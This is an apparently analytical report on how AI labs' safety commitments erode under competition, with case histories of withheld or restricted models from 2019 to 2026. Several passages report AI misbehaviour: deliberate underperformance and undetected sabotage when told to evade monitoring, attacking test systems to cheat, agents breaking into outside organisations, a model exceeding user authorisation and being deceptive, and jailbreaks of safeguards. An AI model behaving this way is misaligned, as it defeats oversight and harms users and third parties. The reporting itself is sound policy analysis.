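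Mistakes in these judgements may not cancel out, because companies under commercial pressure are likely to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals'. Even if each of the three judgements were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only about half the time.

Other industries don't usually treat a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason for a company to weaken its own. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that biosecurity is a partial exception, because people sometimes regard the added risk from another laboratory working with a virus as fairly low if several already do. Those laboratories,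 however, operate under strict oversight.

A company may also remain responsible for harm that would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the worker's disease. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have prevented the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable.

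### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues think competitor clauses could erode safety standards even if companies assess each other perfectly. This could happen suddenly if one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards and several others lower theirs at about the same time. The least responsible developer would then set the standard for everyone.

In Granovetter's model, competitor clauses could make defection spread faster. In the earlier example, five developers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 defected one after another. If four of the five have competitor clauses and treat one violation as sufficient, the thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all five defect by the second round, before anyone has time to condemn the first violation. The clauses permit companies to adjust their safeguards but don't require it, so a company could still hold out.

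Safeguards can weaken gradually, without a flagrant violation. Each company makes a small adjustment that it can justify in isolation, and the increases in risk add up without anyone noticing. If each adjustment raised total risk by 5%, 14 adjustments would multiply it by 1.05¹⁴, or about 1.98. Four developers could nearly double the risk by making three or four adjustments each. Nobody can measure AI risk precisely enough to say whether a real adjustment would add 5%, so this example shows only how quickly small increases compound.

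These adjustments compound because each company compares its decision with the level of risk its rivals have already created. A fixed baseline would prevent this. If all developers measured risk from the same starting year and refused to let the total rise by more than 10%, a second 5% increase would exceed the limit, because two such increases make 10.25%. However, someone would have to track the total, and no regulator or industry body now does so.

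OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would also help. If every company made that promise and judged the others correctly, no competitor clause could push safeguards below the level of the least careful company. But small errors in judgment could still let safeguards fall. For example, two companies might both start with safeguards at 100 points. If each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10% and settles one point above its estimate, the first company drops to 91, the second responds by dropping to 83, and the next two moves take them to 76 and 69. Each believes throughout that it is the more careful one. The decline resembles the one Fischbacher and colleagues expected among conditional cooperators.

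### Weakening a commitment before anyone breaks the norm

Anthropic feared that careful developers might pause while others trained and released models without strong safeguards, and it changed its policy before this had happened. In version 3.0 Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and the July 2026 version contains the same statement. A commitment can therefore weaken because a company expects a violation, before anyone commits one. This is consistent with Bicchieri's account of norms, because a forecast can change what a company expects of others just as a breach can.

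Anthropic loosened its exception over time. The 2023 version applied only if a catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it was enough for another developer to be "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2026, the company no longer had to identify a particular rival or model.

Erosion of this kind is difficult to resist because there is no violator to condemn, and no court or expert committee can establish the facts of something that hasn't happened. Expecting a violation may also help cause one. Once Anthropic has said that it will not take the strictest measures alone, its rivals have less reason to expect it to take them, and they may weaken their own policies in turn. If the expected violation never comes, no particular event will prompt Anthropic to restore its earlier promise.

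Besides fear of what rivals might do, Anthropic cited ambiguous tests, slow government action and security requirements that no company could meet alone as reasons for the revision. The test that Barkett and colleagues proposed for telling learning from normalized deviance gives a mixed result here. The revision followed new information about the limits of safety testing, which suggests learning, but it also made the policy more permissive and gave rivals' conduct more weight. Anthropic's account shows that anticipating rivals' conduct contributed to the change, but not how much.

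The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's rewrite of its policy among his reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety, because it dropped unilateral promises to slow down or stop. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a list of sacrifices it had made for safety, such as delaying the release of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were large, but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them.

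Anthropic has continued to show restraint under the weaker policy. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed a major stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, though no safety incident had prompted this. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

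Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that voluntary steps like these can create a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could spread restraint without a formal promise. But a rival deciding whether to hold back its own model needs to know what Anthropic will do next, and a voluntary delay shows only what Anthropic has done so far.

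## Models withheld or restricted by leading companies, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 leading developers have withheld or restricted several models out of concern about misuse, then released most of them within months, sometimes in a safer version. These decisions show how companies acted, beyond the intentions stated in their frameworks, when holding a model back put them at a disadvantage. Each case tests whether restraint spreads, because rivals could copy it, ignore it or profit from it. The later release also shows whether the company kept to its own condition for releasing the model.

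### GPT-2 and its imitators

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could plausibly continue a passage of text. It published a small version and a technical paper but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training data and the code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. The company called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew other researchers could build a copy, and hoped mainly to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

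In May OpenAI turned its refusal to release the full GPT-2 into a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and checking for misuse between releases. It released a model with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Outside partners studied the larger versions before they were published. OpenAI reported with the final release that a team at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In surveys by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public.

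Several developers followed OpenAI's example. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Hugging Face decided not to release a large version. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their Grover model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a model of a size already available elsewhere. No law required this restraint, so these cases are fairly good evidence that it can spread by example, at least among researchers with little money at stake.

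OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 held only until one group disagreed with it. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described how their team at Brown University had built a 1.5-billion-parameter copy, whose weights they published. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. Connor Leahy had also trained a copy but kept it private, reasoning in *Addendum* that even an imperfect copy might give someone a shortcut to a more powerful model. A single release of open weights is enough to make a model available despite everyone else's restraint, whereas in Granovetter's model of a riot, one person with a low threshold for joining matters only if others follow.

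OpenAI had considered replication from the start. In May it argued that many others could already build something like the 355-million-parameter model, an early form of the marginal-risk reasoning in later safety frameworks. By November other developers had released larger language models than GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives the scarcity of misuse as one reason for releasing the full model. The release broke no promise, but OpenAI went ahead mainly because the danger seemed small, without having found adequate safeguards. Its tool for detecting GPT-2's writing detected about 95% of it, which the company considered too low for the tool to work alone.

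Some researchers dismissed the episode as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. The digital rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release because that side of the argument had received little thoughtful attention. The announcement made OpenAI much better known, but a company that wanted only attention would have had little need for nine months of outside research, some of which showed how to misuse its product. The judgement that has held up best came from Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who said that staging the release did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent.

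### Public release becomes usual, 2022 and 2023

Companies stopped following the precedent under commercial competition. In 2022 the start-up Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, beginning with a version on its own servers. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days later. The company published them that August. OpenAI had been admitting users to its own image generator, DALL·E 2, from a waiting list, but opened it to everyone five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release.

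On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT online for free, and millions of people tried it within weeks. Google had a comparable model, LaMDA, but had largely kept it from the public, partly because such models make false and offensive statements. In January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google intended to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

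The release norm did not yet exist, so none of these releases broke it, and the models had no dangerous capabilities as later frameworks define them. Still, Google's change of pace looks like conditional compliance. It was willing to wait while its rivals waited, and much less willing once one of them had a popular product. Google may also have held LaMDA back because a chatbot threatened its search business, in which case caution was only part of the reason for the delay.

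According to The Decoder, instead of withholding models, companies began to test them, add protections and then ship them. The release norm's condition of "adequate safeguards" comes from this period. Companies still occasionally delayed releases. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed an open-weight model indefinitely to allow more safety tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released it the following month.

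### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that received access for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

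Anthropic published much stronger evidence of danger for Mythos Preview than OpenAI had for GPT-2. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview produced a working attack on known Firefox flaws 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said it would widen access only after developing safeguards against the most dangerous uses and refining them on a less capable model.

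Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model at about the same time, for a small set of companies in its "Trusted Access for Cyber" programme. OpenAI later gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. This was the same kind of restraint as Anthropic's, but OpenAI may not have copied it, since the programme already existed and two companies that discover the same danger may well choose the same precaution. Evidence of copying would be clearer if OpenAI had cancelled a public release after Anthropic's announcement.

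The restriction gained less time than Anthropic expected. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team that tests models for dangerous abilities, predicted that other companies would have similar models in six to 18 months. Eighty days later, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that its new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws, while generating about a third as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol did not produce a complete attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers on its own, so it may have been less dangerous in practice. Even so, a developer that withholds a model for a year can expect rivals to sell something close to it for much of that time.

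Anthropic withheld its model for nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave the organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5. When a user asks Fable for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

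This release seems to have met Anthropic's condition. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, though Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually. The norm does not require perfect safeguards, but the US government objected to these safeguards within three days.

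### The US government intervenes

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The department had previously advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code, does not count as an export. A customer soon sued to overturn the order.

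According to Mayer Brown, press reports traced the order to a US company that had told senior officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the researchers as Amazon's. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and also develops its own, so this is a rare example of one developer exposing a weakness in another's safeguards. The government, which competes with neither company, then imposed the penalty.

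Anthropic answered that the technique had revealed nothing dangerous. In one case it had led Fable to write code that exploited a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if regulators recalled every model with so narrow a weakness, they would halt almost every new release in the industry. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. This was an application dispute, because Anthropic accepted that a dangerous model needs adequate safeguards but denied that Fable's had failed.

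Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The dispute also produced a first attempt at a common standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a way to score jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how far they take a user beyond existing tools;
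- how many kinds of attack they help with;
- how little effort it takes to turn them into an attack;
- how easily others can discover them.

In September OpenAI said it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would expect a dispute over how a norm applies to make the norm more precise in this way. But the draft has a familiar weakness, because a jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if weaker models already offer the same ability. Each careless release by another company would therefore make the next one look less serious.

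Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The Information reported that Altman told staff on 24 June that the release would be limited because the government had requested it. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

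OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, after government testing and meetings with officials. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied the administration had approved the release, saying companies didn't need its permission. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing. Still, it is harder for a company to refuse a request from a government that has just switched off a competitor's best product.

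The administration treated the two companies alike, which limited what either could gain from the other's trouble. Customers who lost access to Fable could still buy GPT-5.5, but OpenAI could not fill the gap by launching its new model without restrictions. By imposing restraint on both companies, the administration made it less of a competitive disadvantage for each, which the repeated game otherwise requires rivals to do themselves. Neither measure applied to Chinese developers of open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

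### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Under its framework, that rating applies to models that can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the measures that followed, including isolated test environments and a pause in internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

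OpenAI reported that the delay caused expensive setbacks to its research, and it put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also estimated that monitoring a model's activity used about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. Anthropic's Fable remained on sale throughout, so Anthropic stood to benefit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that Anthropic also stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, after disclosing on 30 July that some of them had broken into outside organisations. Anthropic was responding to its own failure, so this does not show that one company was following the other.

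OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the delay. By then it had confirmed that the model was Critical, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened the rollout to Anthropic's release of Mythos. The rollout more closely resembles Anthropic's June arrangement, which had one version for the public and stronger abilities for vetted users.

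Whether Astra's release met the norm's condition is less clear than in Fable's case. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the standard in its framework. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

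However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform and sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected. OpenAI responded that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the older model when not told to evade monitoring. That argument is reasonable, but the framework sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so outsiders could not check the conclusion against a fixed standard. OpenAI also faces an allegation that it broke California's AI safety law over Astra.

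### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in keeping to what users had authorised and in telling them what it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. The model was more persistent than earlier ones. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

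OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own conduct, whereas developers had worried mainly about how users might misuse Mythos and the first Astra. The norm against dangerous releases covers both concerns. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

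Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI fairly little because the company still had new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the upgrade back, since a model that does more than its users asked would have annoyed paying customers.

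The reaction suggests that some observers now take the norm for granted. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a researcher at City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with unreliable brakes. In the same piece, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Academics have no stake in OpenAI's sales, so their approval is more informative than a rival's would be, but they cannot make the next company do the same.

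### Separating the norm from other causes

Companies rarely have only one reason to hold a model back. The norm against dangerous releases is a more plausible explanation for some of these decisions than for others, depending on how well other pressures explain them.

| Decision | Other likely pressures | Sign that the norm mattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 released in stages, 2019 | Publicity | Other groups followed without being obliged to |
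| Mythos Preview withheld, April 2026 | Publicity, the cost of running the model | Anthropic named a condition and worked to meet it |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, June 2026 | A legal order | None, since Anthropic objected |
| GPT-5.6 limited to a preview, June 2026 | A government request | Slight, though OpenAI also cited uncertainty about the model's abilities |
| GPT-6 Astra delayed, August 2026 | Political and legal scrutiny | OpenAI's existing framework called for it |
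| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | The same scrutiny, newer models already on sale | OpenAI gave up a planned launch |

The cost of computing probably affected how widely Anthropic offered its models. It charged Mythos Preview's partners $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words), five times OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Fable returned in July, most subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to pay extra. These limits suggest the model was expensive to run. But a company that was only short of computing power could have raised its prices or put customers on a waiting list, and would not have needed to build filters for hacking and biology.

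The effect of the norm is harder to separate from the effect of liability in Astra's case. In the week of the delay, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law when its agents hacked other companies, and instructed it to keep its records. Ignoring its own framework would have created a further legal risk under California law. But OpenAI had first published that framework in December 2023, long before the hacking incidents. The company may have followed its rule because it believed in it or because breaking it had become too risky. Either way, having written the rule down beforehand made the delay more likely.

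The government's treatment of Anthropic may also have influenced OpenAI. After June, every American developer knew that officials could take a product off the market within hours of deciding that its safeguards had failed. Delaying a release voluntarily and telling the White House was a good way to avoid that. If fear of punishment explains the August delay, American developers may become less careful should the administration lose interest.

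### Restriction as advertising or as control

Some sceptics think that companies restrict models to advertise them. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but he thought Anthropic's caution over Mythos was probably warranted. The publicity was valuable, and Graham acknowledged that Anthropic had never formally planned to make that version generally available. Anthropic may therefore have given up less than its announcement implied.

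Evidence from outside Anthropic makes it hard to dismiss the danger as marketing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-generated security reports had gone from obvious rubbish to worth reading within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on them. Neither was describing Mythos in particular, so their accounts are better evidence of the general risk than for any one restriction. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Dario Amodei to tone down the company's warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They would have had little reason to want this if they thought alarm was good for sales.

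The other suspicion is that restricted access gives AI companies power over everyone who needs their models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments by early June. A security firm without access may fall behind one that has it. Selective access also let the developers earn money from their models' most dangerous abilities while they were considering going public. One of Fable's filters blocks attempts to copy the model through distillation, which protects Anthropic's interests as well as protecting the public from an unguarded copy.

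However, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to its partners and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It also released Fable to the public instead of keeping the whole model scarce. Control is therefore unlikely to be its only motive, but choosing who gets access still gives it power. Since June, Anthropic has shared that power with the government. When the Commerce Department first eased its order, on 26 June, it exempted only "certain trusted partners", and those organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before anyone else.

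## Open-weight releases by developers outside the norm

In June 2026 the US government could make Anthropic switch off Fable because Anthropic controlled access to the model. The government had no such power over Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Chinese developers released with open weights in the second half of the year.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, never signed the Seoul commitments, so critics cannot accuse it of breaking them. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, did sign, under the name Zhipu, but METR's later list included no safety framework from the company, and GLM-5.3 may not be advanced enough for the commitments to cover it. In practice both companies are outside the norm, and other developers have little hope of restraining either one by citing its own rules.

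### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or repair filters, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the institute's testers got it to comply without undoing the training, by asking again a few times.

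With open weights, unlike with a hosted model, users can also keep their data on their own machines, and no company can change or withdraw the model they depend on. Hugging Face needed this independence when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Safeguards kept leading American models from helping, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

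### The government tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In their main test, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. The later steps take longer and demand more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so counting steps understates how far behind Kimi K3 was. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser,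 Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome. The best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal using the public versions would have to get past those safeguards. The gap in ability between Kimi K3 and its American rivals is therefore larger than the gap in what criminals could get from them.

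UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. But the test used a simulated network with no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. It is debatable whether such a model is dangerous enough for the release norm to apply, and Semafor judged in July that Chinese open models could not yet do much damage. The British and American governments could not have delayed the release in any case. Moonshot later published the weights under a licence that allows anyone to modify them.

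### GLM-5.3 and the comparison with Mythos

On 14 August Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. It used the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai argued that defenders needed an "open shield" but, according to Axios, also admitted that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication.

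Z.ai's precautions resemble the restricted access that American developers offer, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August news article, describes them as temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and the requirement has no end date.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, later claimed that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. Z.ai's own results in the model card *GLM-5.3* support only part of that claim.

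| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's best model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks from known flaws) | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed within six hours, out of 869) | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as the American models at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks. OpenAI had said GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with the original Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so GLM-5.3 probably also fell well short of Mythos Preview on that benchmark.

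Z.ai said GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown "faster than we expected", although it had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. Other groups with enough money and skill can also train an open-weight model further, so a safety test before release may underestimate what the model will eventually be able to do.

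On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai could easily dismiss the warning because OpenAI was a competitor and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Z.ai published the weights as planned.

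### How much time defenders have

The delay between a closed model and an open one of similar ability gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. In July AISI estimated the delay in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on 16 October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The two organisations used different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap widened again over the summer. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind at its launch, it matched closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This is another reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview.

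A model that is months behind can still be useful to attackers, particularly if it is cheap. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Some defenders have much less than six months. Browser developers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update, and attackers can study that code to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks let a malicious website steal files from a visitor's computer, though an attacker would still have to lure people to the site.

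### Moonshot limits Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 24 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed data related to hacking from the model's training. The new model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without the measures scored 90.5%. The Indian Express also reports that the company promised to try not to publish weights that advance the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability.

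No American company or government could have forced Moonshot to take these measures, so they are the best evidence so far that restraint can spread to an outsider. Removing the data also suits open weights better than training a model to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just remove the refusals. The measures raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%.

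However, Kimi K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so Moonshot only slowed the growth of the ability it was publishing. The promise about the "absolute frontier" is weak too. Read literally, it allows Moonshot to publish anything up to the level of the best model in the world, even counting models such as Mythos 5 that only vetted organisations can use. This is marginal-risk reasoning with a generous baseline, because it includes abilities that most criminals cannot get. As long as Chinese developers remain months behind, the promise would rarely require Moonshot to withhold a model.

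### China's draft export controls

Eight days before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. A commerce ministry spokesperson cited the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

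Developers would also need a licence to export the weights of their most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three thresholds, any of which would be enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train the model, about five times as many as for any Chinese model so far.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
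- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

These criteria are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. GLM-5.3 is much better than Kimi K3 at developing attacks, though it has 753 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The ranking criterion might cover GLM-5.3, but the draft names no organisation to do the ranking.

The proposal is not a Chinese version of the release norm. ChinaTalk reads its controls on advanced models mainly as protection for intellectual property, and the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. The proposal also exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about three trillion parameters, by 4 November, while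 the government was still accepting comments. The proposal may have encouraged the company to publish sooner, whether or not it also made the company more cautious.

### Why the outsiders showed some restraint

The draft controls are unlikely to have caused Moonshot to remove the hacking data. A company chooses its training data long before it launches a model, and Moonshot launched this one only eight days after the draft appeared. Moonshot may have known what officials were planning, but Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 two months earlier, when the public signals from Beijing favoured openness. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026), though he also warned about the pace of AI.

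American threats are a more plausible cause, but they were mostly about intellectual property. After Kimi K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible when Chinese companies used distillation to steal intellectual property, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Removing hacking data would not protect Moonshot against that charge. To address the risks of open models, the administration had also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off their American business unless the government granted a licence. It backed off for the time being after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Just Security reports that 179 AI companies signed a letter against restrictions, and that OpenAI, Google,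 SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had blacklisted no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

The United States has since made it harder for Chinese developers to train large models. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some overseas data centres that rent advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that losing all such access could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. That would give defenders more time, but because the rule affects careful and careless developers equally, it gives them no reason to add safeguards.

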